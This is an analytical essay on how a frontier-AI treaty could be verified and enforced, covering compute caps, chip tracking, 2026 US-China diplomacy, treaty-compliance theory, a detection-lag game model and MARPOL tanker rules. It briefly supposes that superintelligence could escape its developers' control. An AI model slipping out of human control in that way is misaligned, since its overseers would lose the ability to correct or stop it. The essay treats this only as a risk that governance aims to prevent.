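# Compliance with a frontier-AI treaty: enforcement, verification and the role of commercial interest

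## What would a frontier-AI treaty require, and what would count as complying with it?

In a frontier-AI treaty, states would accept limits or conditions on developing the most capable general-purpose AI models, most of which now come from a handful of companies in the United States and China. No such treaty exists. Researchers have drafted a full text, the leaders of about twenty countries have called for work towards an institution that could help verify a treaty, and the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI risks but not to limit development. The case for a treaty rests on dangers that cross borders: cyberattacks and biological weapons that AI makes easier, military instability, and systems that humans can no longer control. People who disagree about the size of these dangers can still ask what a treaty would have to require and how to tell whether states were complying.

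### Training runs, chips and FLOP

A modern AI model is essentially a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which determine the output it produces for any input. A developer feeds data through the model, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters a little at a time until the model performs well. A computation that adjusts parameters this way is called a training run. Developers usually start with pre-training on very large general datasets, then use post-training to adapt the model to particular tasks or behaviours. Running the finished model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's answer to a question, is called inference.

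Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic step on a chip. The total is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can perform per second, the share of that speed the run achieves in practice, and the running time in seconds. The H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that policy papers use as a unit of computing capacity, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second under realistic but optimistic conditions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calculates on that basis that sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At the same rate per chip, a data centre with 100,000 H100s, among the largest of 2025, would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours.

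That gap explains why most proposals focus on chips. Code and know-how can be copied easily, but thousands of expensive, specialised processors have to be manufactured, housed and powered. Few factories can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines needed to make them. China has a growing supply chain of its own, so the bottleneck is only partial. Even so, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that tracking chips from the factory onwards would be more reliable than searching for secret data centres.

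### Four kinds of rule

A treaty's rules could take at least four forms. These would affect a developer's work differently, and they differ even more in what an outsider would need to see to verify compliance.

A cap on training computation forbids training runs above a certain size, such as 10²⁴ FLOP. This is attractive because a developer knows the size of a run before starting it, whereas nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but settle for limiting computation because it is the available proxy.

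States could also accept a duty to declare what they have and let others monitor it, though this would not by itself limit AI development. A government might have to register every large cluster of chips on its territory, update the register every three months and let foreign inspectors count the chips. The obvious precedent is nuclear monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which covers more than 700 declared facilities. Without some such duty, states would have to trust one another to observe a cap, and the likely parties have little trust in each other.

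Under a duty to test before deployment, a developer could release a model only after evaluators had examined it, for example to see whether it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Evaluators examine the model itself, which a cap does not require. But by then the model already exists, so someone can steal it or use it inside the company. A duty only to test also doesn't specify what must happen if the results are bad.

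A duty to meet a safety standard closes that last gap by specifying the result a developer must achieve. For example, a developer might have to hold a model back until it could show that its security would keep state-backed hackers from stealing the model's parameters. Scher and Thiergart think an ideal agreement might make frontier development depend on international approval of a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. They worked with computation thresholds instead because AI safety was not yet understood well enough to define what a good safety case contains.

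The rules closest to a treaty's purpose are the hardest to check. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by the Chinese and Western researchers Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), treats this as a problem of translating governance goals into concrete claims that another party can test. One such claim is "This run used less than 10²⁴ FLOP", whereas "This model is safe" is not yet concrete enough to test.

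### One treaty in full

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation. Researchers there think that superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task) would probably lead to human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. Their draft is therefore at the strict end of the range, and they intend its restrictions to last for decades if necessary. It combines a cap with extensive duties to make declarations and allow monitoring. They describe its numbers as best guesses.

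| Activity | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | above 10²⁴ FLOP | ban |
| Post-training a model that predates the treaty | above 10²³ FLOP | ban |
| Training below those caps | above 10²² FLOP | advance report, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site, approved methods only |
| Small-scale training | below 10²² FLOP | no report or approval |
| Holding a cluster of AI chips | more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 in 2025) | only in declared facilities under monitoring |

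The training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would constrain developers immediately. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed the cap by then. People could keep using those models but could not improve them much. A technical body could grant exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles.

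Within 120 days of the draft treaty's entry into force, each party would have to find its chip clusters, gather them in declared facilities and submit a register, to be renewed at least every 90 days. It would also have to give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. Inspectors would track new chips from fabrication to installation and continuously monitor how owners use them. Parties would have to stop research on more efficient training methods, better AI chips, and ways of training across many small sites that would escape monitoring. Penalties would range from sanctions to military action against data centres as a last resort.

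An Executive Council would govern all this, initially with two members, the United States and China, which reflects where frontier AI comes from. A party that suspects a hidden site can request a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours, but the Council has to approve the request by consensus. Each of the two states whose cheating would matter most could therefore block an inspection of itself. The draft compensates in part by having both run independent verification with their own intelligence services, and a refusal would itself be informative. Even so, the guarantee of access is weaker than the 24-hour deadline suggests.

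### States sign, companies act

Private companies train the leading models, and a treaty between states does not ordinarily bind companies directly. Any frontier-AI treaty therefore has two levels of obligation. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, each party promises not to conduct forbidden training runs and not to permit anyone in its jurisdiction to conduct them. The second promise would matter more. To keep it, a government needs domestic law, an agency that can apply the law and penalties large enough to deter a very rich company. The United States has passed domestic laws to implement earlier treaties. After it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed an implementation act in 1998 to bring American firms into line, and it amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances.

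Even a modest arrangement, such as the channel the United States and China plan for warning each other of serious AI incidents, depends on companies disclosing those incidents to their own governments. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report such incidents.

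The one legally binding international treaty devoted to AI requires its parties to address risks from private actors but lets them choose how. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, opened this treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union were among the first to sign, as Irish Tech News reported, and the Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories by June 2026. Ukraine, for example, declared that it would take "other appropriate measures" on private entities, according to the Dutch government's treaty database.

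After signing, states must also ratify the convention. It enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including three Council of Europe members, as BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* explains. The Council of Europe announced that the European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026, but in mid-2026 the Dutch government's treaty database still gave no date of entry into force, even for the EU. The convention concerns whether the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A developer could respect all three while training a model of any size, so the convention would not limit frontier AI even if it entered into force.

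A violation can come from a company that breaks a law its government sincerely tries to enforce, or from a government that passes the law but ignores breaches of it or runs the forbidden project itself. Scher and Thiergart plan for cheating by well-resourced states, which is harder to deal with because the authority that should catch the violator is helping it.

### What counts as compliance

Paper compliance means meeting a rule's formal demands, such as passing laws, filing reports and completing tests, while the conduct that the rule targets continues. For example, a state might enact the cap, file its register on time and admit every inspector while one of its companies trains a model that exceeds the cap in an unlisted building. Substantive compliance is conduct that achieves what the rule's drafters intended.

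Paper compliance doesn't require lying. A developer required only to test a model could run every test, publish alarming results and release the model the next day without breaking the rule. If a treaty capped only single training runs, a developer could train a model up to the limit, stop, and continue in what it calls a new run. Careful drafting helps. Scher and colleagues define a training run broadly enough to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two common forms of post-training, and they separately cap further work on older models. But people can still dispute what the drafters intended, particularly for safety standards, and some arguments about compliance will really be about what the parties agreed to.

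Three more terms describe how other parties respond. Monitoring means continuously collecting data, such as camera footage of a chip cluster or records of its power use. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps a rule. Scher and Thiergart describe verification mechanisms as giving one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations, though these mechanisms rarely provide proof. Enforcement means penalizing a violator or withholding benefits from it. A treaty can have any of these without the others. Cameras are of little use if nobody has the authority to draw conclusions from the footage, and a well-documented violation may go unpunished.

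Compliance also differs from effectiveness, which is whether the treaty reduces the risk it addresses. Parties could fully comply with a training cap while the risk grew, because algorithmic progress lets developers get the same capability from less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. If that continued for three years, a run at the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that needed 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 27 times as much, when the treaty began. To hold capability steady, the parties would have to lower the cap to about 4 × 10²² FLOP. They would also have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters from sixteen H100s to less than one, so inspectors would have to look for single chips.

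Because of this arithmetic, the draft restricts research as well as computation, a step its drafters call controversial and normally a bad idea. Restricting research may keep the cap on computation effective, but prohibited research is much harder to observe than a building full of processors.

Inference is a second reason that compliance might not make the treaty effective. The draft mostly leaves people free to run existing models, on the judgement that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence by doing research themselves. Models have advanced a great deal since. Scher and colleagues concede that once a dangerous model exists, a treaty has to control what people run as well as what they train, and that they do not know how hard this would be to monitor. A cap that might have been enough in 2025 could therefore achieve less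 today, even with the same level of compliance.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The President of the Republic of Finland published it with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators who have enough access to assess risks. They also want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), as Anews reported in *Norway, Finland propose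 international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

The appeal outlines three of the four kinds of rule, but not a cap. It is not binding and specifies no thresholds, and the Hindustan Times (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing from the first signatories. The absence of the United States and China matters most, because a testing regime without them would miss most frontier developers.

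cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reported an objection from Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil-rights organisation in Berlin, that a global agreement takes years to negotiate while the companies carry on. He wants the EU and the US government to enforce existing European law and laws against hacking, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions. This could probably start sooner, but it would not give the US and China assurance about each other's developers, which is the main thing a treaty could add.

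At a summit in Washington in late September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI) and on the channel for incidents. Neither side had made clear which incidents would call for its use (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). But Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and he put the American lead at a year or more. At home, his administration has turned to a voluntary commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed on 29 September.

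The November round achieved somewhat less than expected. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. His account, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, mentions neither shared testing practices nor a working incident channel. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave a more general version, quoted by Rediff in *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI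 under human control.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the military understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) observes that neither government has explained how it will work. Without a text, it is hard to say what would violate the understanding. It also covers the use of AI in war but not the training of AI. In the same week, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, and the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips.

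Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested after the September summit that such limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows, VOA reported, though he thought talks could still build some confidence. Scher and colleagues' staged plan for a full treaty starts with transparency and confidence-building measures, and a working incident channel would be one of these.

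## Why do states keep treaties, and what does a high compliance rate prove?

Whether a channel for reporting AI incidents could grow into a treaty that states keep depends partly on why they keep other treaties. Lawyers and political scientists have argued about this since the early 1990s, mostly using agreements on weapons, trade and pollution. The managerial school thinks that states generally mean to keep their treaties, and that those that fall short usually need help. The enforcement school thinks that compliance is high mostly because most treaties require little. A strict cap on training would require a great deal, so the two schools would give its drafters different advice.

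### The case for helping violators

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes 1993) sets out the managerial view of why states keep treaties. Officials can't keep recalculating the costs and benefits of every treaty, so they follow the rules by default, and anyone who proposes an open violation has a lot of persuading to do. States also choose which treaties to sign and often spend years bargaining over the text, so the terms should fit their interests fairly well. Finally, governments regard treaties as binding. If the Soviet Union had built a missile-defence system when no treaty forbade it, the United States would have made a limited military or political reply, but building the same system in breach of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty would have endangered cooperation of every kind.

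Chayes and Chayes call high compliance an assumption that nobody can verify, although critics describe it as the managerial school's main finding. Chayes and Chayes see no sensible way to count compliance, since a count would require deciding, for example, how much Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey and Jordan should weigh against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

When a state does fall short, they look first for causes other than deliberate defiance, such as ambiguity in the treaty. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main postwar trade treaty, prohibited import quotas. When American steelmakers demanded protection, the Nixon administration arranged for Japanese producers to limit their sales "voluntarily", and lawyers could argue either way about whether this broke the rule.

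States also fail to comply with treaties because they lack the capacity. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because only governments test them. A promise to cut sulphur emissions is harder to keep because power stations and drivers produce the emissions, so the state needs a working system to regulate them. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half the members had fully reported their consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, and most of the others were developing countries that lacked the expertise. Rich states can fail too. Iraq's nuclear weapons programme drew on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, despite both countries' export controls. A frontier-AI treaty would resemble the sulphur case more than the test ban, because companies conduct the training runs.

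Large economic changes also take time, so an early snapshot can make a state that is moving towards compliance look like a violator.

The managerial remedies are better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency. Chayes and Chayes have little faith in sanctions, which are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. They also think states can tolerate some violations of a treaty, much as American police tolerate drivers who go about ten miles an hour over the limit. Their main example is a large Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although the ABM Treaty allowed such radars only at the edge of the country. The United States complained for years, the Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar, and the treaty stayed in force throughout. But the United States had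 also tied progress on future arms control to a solution, which comes close to a penalty, so the case supports the managerial school less than it first seems to.

### Easy treaties and deep ones

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply but question what this proves, because governments can choose treaties they will have no trouble keeping. They imagine a school-board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the school orchestras. She counts the mistakes at concerts and finds no more in her own district than in one that kept its rehearsals, but an orchestra with little time to rehearse will choose easier music.

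The depth of cooperation is how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe that alternative, so researchers estimate it from the situation at signature or from the earlier trend. By this measure, some celebrated treaties were shallow. The first US-Soviet agreement on strategic arms froze the number of land-based missile launchers at a time when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the two arsenals to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Both governments could comply while doing much of what they had planned anyway.

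The later START agreement cut warheads by about 40 percent without any enforcement provisions, which looks like a counterexample. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what it would have done without the agreement. This is reasonable, but it also shows how easily one can explain away an awkward case when a treaty's depth is measured against what states would have done without it.

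Their model of two countries setting tariffs shows why deeper treaties should need more enforcement. Without a treaty, each country charges a tariff of 100 percent. Both are better off if both cut their tariffs, but each does better still by cheating while the other complies. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. Threatening two periods without cooperation is enough to enforce a cut of 5 percent, but even a threat to end cooperation forever cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent. These figures depend on the payoffs chosen, but in general the cheater must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gains by cheating, regardless of how much the victim has lost.

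Downs and colleagues also doubt that most serious violations are innocent. Under the agreements of eleven international fisheries commissions, the main violators were often developed states that could have monitored their own fleets but saw little reason to restrain their fishermen when other states would not. Between the world wars, Japan and Italy each built a cruiser about 20 percent larger than announced, which is hard to blame on unclear wording. Even the rules on oil tankers, a favourite success story of the managerial school, gave ports the power to detain ships. Because Downs and colleagues picked these cases as counterexamples, the cases show that self-interested cheating happens but not how common it is.

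Even if enforcement is useful, states may limit it because their leaders expect to want to cheat occasionally. In trade, leaders prefer penalties high enough to prevent constant violations but low enough to accept during a recession, when domestic industries will pay most for protection. A government unsure whether it will want to race ahead in AI in three years would have a similar reason to keep penalties light.

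### The correlation between depth and enforcement

*Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs 1998) reports a statistical study of the 50 multilateral environmental agreements in a United Nations register that were in force and that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, five were too vague to classify with confidence, and ten specified sanctions, fines or domestic enforcement. Downs and his colleagues scored each agreement for enforcement and for depth. They measured depth by how much behaviour had changed since signature, according to recent published accounts of the agreement's effects. The correlation between the two scores was 0.74, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

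Downs calls the depth measure "admittedly crude". It appears to count any change after signature as an effect of the agreement, including change that new technology would have brought anyway. The sample excludes arms control, trade and every agreement that the United States declined to sign. It contains only ten clearly enforced agreements, so a few cases could strongly affect the result. The correlation suggests that states tend to attach penalties to their deeper agreements, but it doesn't establish that penalties make states comply. Downs acknowledges that the cleanest test would compare many deep agreements that differed only in enforcement, and states seldom create such pairs.

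Downs's reply to a common managerial argument seems stronger. Managerialists point out that treaty bodies rarely punish anyone. But states rarely need to carry out a threat that works, so punishment would be rare whether enforcement was effective or irrelevant. Downs also argues that the causes of non-compliance that managerialists cite can be deliberate. Negotiators may leave a term vague because they could not agree on it, and a government may later use the vagueness as cover. A state's capacity to comply depends partly on how much effort its leaders choose to make. If violators receive money to help them comply, other states may conclude that falling short has no serious consequences.

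The two approaches also suggest different ways to start a treaty. Chayes and Chayes favour starting with modest duties and tightening them. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer required only cooperation on matters such as research, but within five years its parties had agreed to phase out the main ozone-depleting chemicals. Downs compared two groups of environmental agreements. Fourteen began with broad membership and soft obligations, while seven began with few members and had much stronger enforcement. The typical agreement in the small, strict group achieved significantly more, even after he controlled for size, and nearly a third of the broad agreements seemed to have achieved nothing. The strict agreements also expanded their membership by an average of 308 percent. Seven cases are not many, but they give some support to starting a frontier-AI treaty with the few states that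 matter most, provided those states will accept enforcement.

### Do treaties change states, or do willing states sign?

A high compliance rate can also mislead because the states that sign differ from those that don't. The most detailed argument about this concerns the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Members that accept Article VIII of its founding agreement promise not to restrict payments abroad for imports, interest and other current transactions. Acceptance is voluntary and permanent, and the IMF rarely punishes violators. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argued that acceptance still changes what governments do, because a government that breaks this public promise loses its reputation with investors and traders. She estimated that acceptance made a government up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions.

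*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) reached a more sceptical conclusion from the same data, which covered up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26 percent of the yearly observations and non-signatories in 76 percent, but countries chose whether to sign, so this gap may partly reflect differences that existed beforehand. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent in roughly the four years before signature, and the IMF generally urged members to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions. Much of the improvement therefore came before the legal obligation. To separate the effect of signing from the reasons for signing, von Stein modelled the decision to sign together with later conduct, allowing unmeasured factors such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy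 to influence both. This model gave an effect of about 13 percentage points, compared with the 27 Simmons had found.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can attract willing states and still constrain them later, when keeping the promise becomes inconvenient. A government may also remove restrictions early because it is about to be bound, in which case part of the fall before signature is an effect of the treaty. They also argued that most of the gap between the estimates of 27 and 13 points came from other modelling choices, especially the treatment of time since a country's last restriction. When they held those choices fixed, allowing for selection lowered the estimate only from about 16 points to 13, although the margin of error on the lower figure included zero. They then matched signatories with similar non-signatories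 and got an effect close to the original. But matching can only use measured characteristics, so it does not resolve von Stein's concern about unmeasured ones.

Article VIII probably had some constraining effect, but its size is uncertain. The effect of a US-China treaty on AI would be even harder to measure, because there would be no comparable group of non-signatories. Both governments would presumably sign only when both found restraint worthwhile, so good compliance over the first year or two would be weak evidence of what either would do if an election or a technical breakthrough changed its mind.

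### How long can cheating go unnoticed?

The political scientist Xinyuan Dai observes that work on international institutions since the mid-1980s has relied largely on one simple model, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both sides gain from mutual restraint, but either gains more by cheating while the other complies. The model also shows how quickly inspectors would need to detect a violation.

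Suppose two states agree to restrain AI development. Each receives R in every period in which both comply. A state that cheats receives T, which is larger than R, in each period until the other state discovers the cheating, after a detection lag of k periods. Cooperation then collapses for good, and each state receives P per period, which is smaller than R. Each period of delay multiplies a payoff's present value by d, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that covers both impatience and the chance that the arrangement will have ended for some other reason.

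A state that always complies receives R now, dR in the next period, d²R in the one after, and so on. The total is

R / (1 − d).

A state that starts cheating receives T for k periods and P from then on, which comes to

[T(1 − dᵏ) + dᵏP] / (1 − d).

Compliance is at least as good as cheating if R ≥ T(1 − dᵏ) + dᵏP. Rearranging gives the condition for restraint to hold:

dᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The numerator on the right is what the cheater gains in each period before discovery. The denominator is how far its payoff falls once the other state finds out. A longer lag makes dᵏ smaller because the punishment comes later.

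If T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. Restraint holds with a lag of six periods, when dᵏ is 0.531, but with a lag of seven dᵏ falls to 0.478 and a state gains more by cheating.

The tolerable lag is shorter if the victim would eventually forgive the cheater, because permanent collapse is the harshest response available within this game. Outside penalties, such as sanctions, would lengthen the tolerable lag. The model also assumes that discovery is certain and free of error. When evidence is unreliable, Downs recommends demanding more proof before punishing, because retaliating against violations that never happened can destroy an agreement. Collecting proof takes time, so in practice k has to include that time and any delay in deciding how to respond.

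### Faster progress and decisive leads

If each period is a month, the example allows six months of undetected cheating. Faster AI progress could change this. The payoffs in the table are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

| Assumption | Values | (T − R)/(T − P) | Longest tolerable lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, d = 0.9 | 0.50 | 6 months |
| The future counts for less | d = 0.81 | 0.50 | 3 months |
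| A month of cheating gains more | T = 9 | 0.75 | 2 months |
| The cheater keeps some advantage after discovery | cheater's P = 2 | 0.67 | 3 months |
| An open race is far more dangerous | P = −5 | 0.20 | 15 months |
| The lead is decisive | cheater's P = 3 or more | 1 or more | none |

If states discount the future mainly because new technology may soon overtake the agreement, the second row shows the effect of progress moving twice as fast. Two months of change then happen in one, so the monthly discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.9², or 0.81, and the tolerable lag halves. Faster progress probably also raises T, because a month of secret training produces a larger advantage. If both changes happen together, with d = 0.81 and T = 9, the tolerable lag is only one month.

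The fourth row reflects a problem particular to AI. Since a large data centre could exceed the draft treaty's training cap within hours, inspectors may often discover a violation only after the model exists. The cheater would keep that model even if the other state resumed its own development.

Faster progress could also help, by making governments more afraid of a race. If both governments think an unrestrained race would probably end in disaster, the collapse of the agreement is a much heavier punishment for cheating. In the fifth row, this makes a lag of more than a year tolerable. So faster progress shortens the tolerable lag only if its effect on the gains from cheating, or on how heavily governments discount the future, outweighs the added fear of a race.

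The argument fails if a short lead is decisive. If some months of secret development gave the cheater systems powerful enough to block any later punishment, for example by disabling the other side's computers or weapons, it would never have to accept P. If its payoff after discovery is at least R, the right-hand side of the condition is 1 or more, while dᵏ is below 1 for any lag, so no amount of patience makes compliance the better choice. A state that suspects its rival is close to such a lead also has a defensive reason to cheat, even if it would prefer that both held back.

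In that situation, the other side has to detect the project early enough to stop it before the lead becomes decisive. Arms controllers have long used a similar standard. Chayes and Chayes report that officials in the Carter administration considered verification adequate if the United States could identify significant evasions in time to respond effectively. Missiles take years to build and deploy in large numbers, so this standard left a good deal of time to detect evasions.

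It is unclear how much room AI would leave a state to respond to a rival's lead. When Trump put the American lead over China at a year or more, China could still respond to American moves. If he was right, a lead of that size was not decisive. But it might be decisive once AI systems can do much of the research needed to build their successors, because an early advantage could then grow quickly.

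### What the schools would dispute about AI

The most important disagreement would probably be about whether T is larger than R. Someone who expects superintelligence to escape its developers' control would say that the cheater endangers itself along with everyone else. If both governments believed this, neither would want to cheat, and a treaty would mainly need to clarify the rules and reassure each side about the other. Managerial methods work best on that kind of problem. The enforcement school would reply that governments' beliefs are what matter, and that a president who refuses to slow down evidently sees an advantage in being ahead. The temptation to cheat may also depend on the rule. A state might gain little by hiding a serious accident but a lot by secretly training a model that is good at cyberattacks.

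They would also interpret violations differently. If an American or Chinese company exceeded the cap, a managerialist would first ask whether the definition of a training run was clear and whether the national regulator had enough skilled staff. These are fair questions, given how new the rules would be. But both governments are rich and technically capable, so Downs would suspect that a government with an understaffed regulator wanted it that way. Offering to clarify the rules and pay for more inspectors would test this at little expense, since a government that wanted to comply would have little reason to refuse.

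A third dispute concerns small violations. The ABM Treaty survived the Soviet Union's prohibited radar at Krasnoyarsk because one radar didn't threaten the strategic balance. A managerialist might treat a training run slightly above the cap the same way. This is sensible if capability rises smoothly with computation and the other side can catch up, but much riskier if a little extra training could produce a model that speeds up further research.

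Finally, the payoffs can change. Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have produced more international cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. A cheap method for making AI systems safe might let states give up less by complying, and a frightening accident might make racing less attractive. Cheaper training would have the opposite effect, much as the falling relative cost of nuclear weapons had, by their account, begun to weaken the non-proliferation regime by the mid-1990s.

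## What makes a rule change conduct and not only paperwork?

A treaty's drafters have little control over how much each side would gain by cheating, but they can usually choose among several ways to write a rule for a given goal. The record on oil tankers, Asian banks and diesel cars suggests that this choice strongly affects whether anyone behaves differently.

### Two rules for the same oil

After delivering its cargo, an oil tanker used to fill some of its tanks with seawater as ballast and wash out the others. The oil clinging to the tanks, about 0.4 percent of the cargo, mixed with the water, and the captain pumped the mixture overboard. An average voyage put 400 tons of oil in the sea this way. According to *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell 1995), tankers discharged a million tons or more a year, about twice the amount spilled in accidents.

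MARPOL, the international convention on pollution from ships, used two kinds of rule against oil pollution from tankers. One limited how much oil captains could discharge. They could leave no visible trace near coasts and release at most 60 litres per mile further out. Over a whole ballast voyage, they could release no more than 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity, which is less than seven tons for a ship that carries 100,000 tons. The other required equipment: segregated tanks, which keep ballast water away from the oil, and systems that wash the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of seawater. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one or the other, those built from 1980 to 1982 needed segregated tanks, and later ones needed both.

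In *Regime design matters*, Mitchell (1994) found much higher compliance with the equipment rule than with the discharge limits, although cost and industry support both favored the limits. Oil companies had helped to propose the limits, while most shipping states objected to the equipment. Segregated tanks added $5 million to the price of a ship and $1,500 to each voyage, with no economic benefit to the owner. Both rules covered the same countries over the same period, and both gave owners strong economic reasons to cheat, so Mitchell attributes the difference to how the rules worked.

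One of Mitchell's own figures complicates this, because careful handling of the oily water could save $17,000 a voyage in recovered oil. Part of the explanation is probably that independent owners often carried other people's oil. The oil companies particularly liked the 1/15,000 limit because it would force those owners to conserve oil they would otherwise dump. A commercial benefit does little for compliance if the person who decides whether to comply does not receive it.

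### Who could see a breach, and who could act

Mitchell explains the difference in a study abridged in *International Law and International Relations* (Simmons and Steinberg 2007). A tanker making ten trips a year for thirty years had 300 chances to break the total discharge limit, but only one to break the equipment rule. Patrols had to search wide areas of ocean for slicks, and often could not tell which ship had left them. The captain's own record book was not a reliable source. Inspectors at oil-loading ports could have caught violators, since a ship that arrived with perfectly clean tanks had almost certainly dumped its oil. But oil-exporting states did not want to drive tankers to a neighbour's port, and Mitchell found no record of a prosecution under the 1/15,000 limit.

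An owner who wanted a tanker without the required equipment needed the cooperation of a shipbuilder, an insurer and a classification society (a private body that surveys ships and certifies their condition). All three would have known about the violation before it happened.

The discharge and equipment rules also gave enforcement authority to different states. Only the flag state, where the owner had registered the ship, could prosecute discharges on the high seas. Flag states had little reason to prosecute, because they earn fees from registration and owners could easily move their ships to a more lenient state. Coastal states had good reason to prosecute when oil reached their beaches, but they lacked the authority. Under the equipment rule, any state could inspect a ship in its port and detain it. In 1982, fourteen European maritime authorities agreed to inspect a quarter of the ships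 entering their ports, although several of their governments had voted against segregated tanks. In reports to the International Maritime Organization, the share of ships with missing or inaccurate pollution certificates fell from 9 percent to 1 percent between 1984 and 1990.

The penalties also differed greatly. From 1983 to 1990, port and coastal states convicted and fined less than a third of the violators they detected. The average fine never exceeded $7,000, so an owner whose ship was caught could expect to pay less than about $2,300, and undetected slicks brought no fine. By contrast, detention cost several thousand dollars a day, and refitting a ship could cost millions. A tanker without the right certificate could not get insurance, which effectively put it out of business.

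Few states detained a tanker, and none did before MARPOL took effect in 1983. But a few large oil importers were enough to make the threat of detention serious, because an owner who avoided their ports lost some of the best markets. This supports Downs's point that an effective threat seldom has to be carried out. The equipment rule also reassured owners that their competitors were paying for the same equipment, whereas an owner who obeyed the discharge limits had to assume that others were dumping oil to save money.

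American pressure alone does not explain why owners equipped their ships, because the United States accounted for less than 5 percent of new tankers and less than 20 percent of oil imports. Owners could have equipped only enough ships for the American trade. The United States did help to get the rule adopted, because other states accepted it largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more.

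The study covers only shipping, which had an unusual advantage. Ships already needed surveys and insurance, so governments could add a few items to an existing checklist. AI data centres do not yet have an equivalent of the classification societies that survey ships.

### How banks complied on paper

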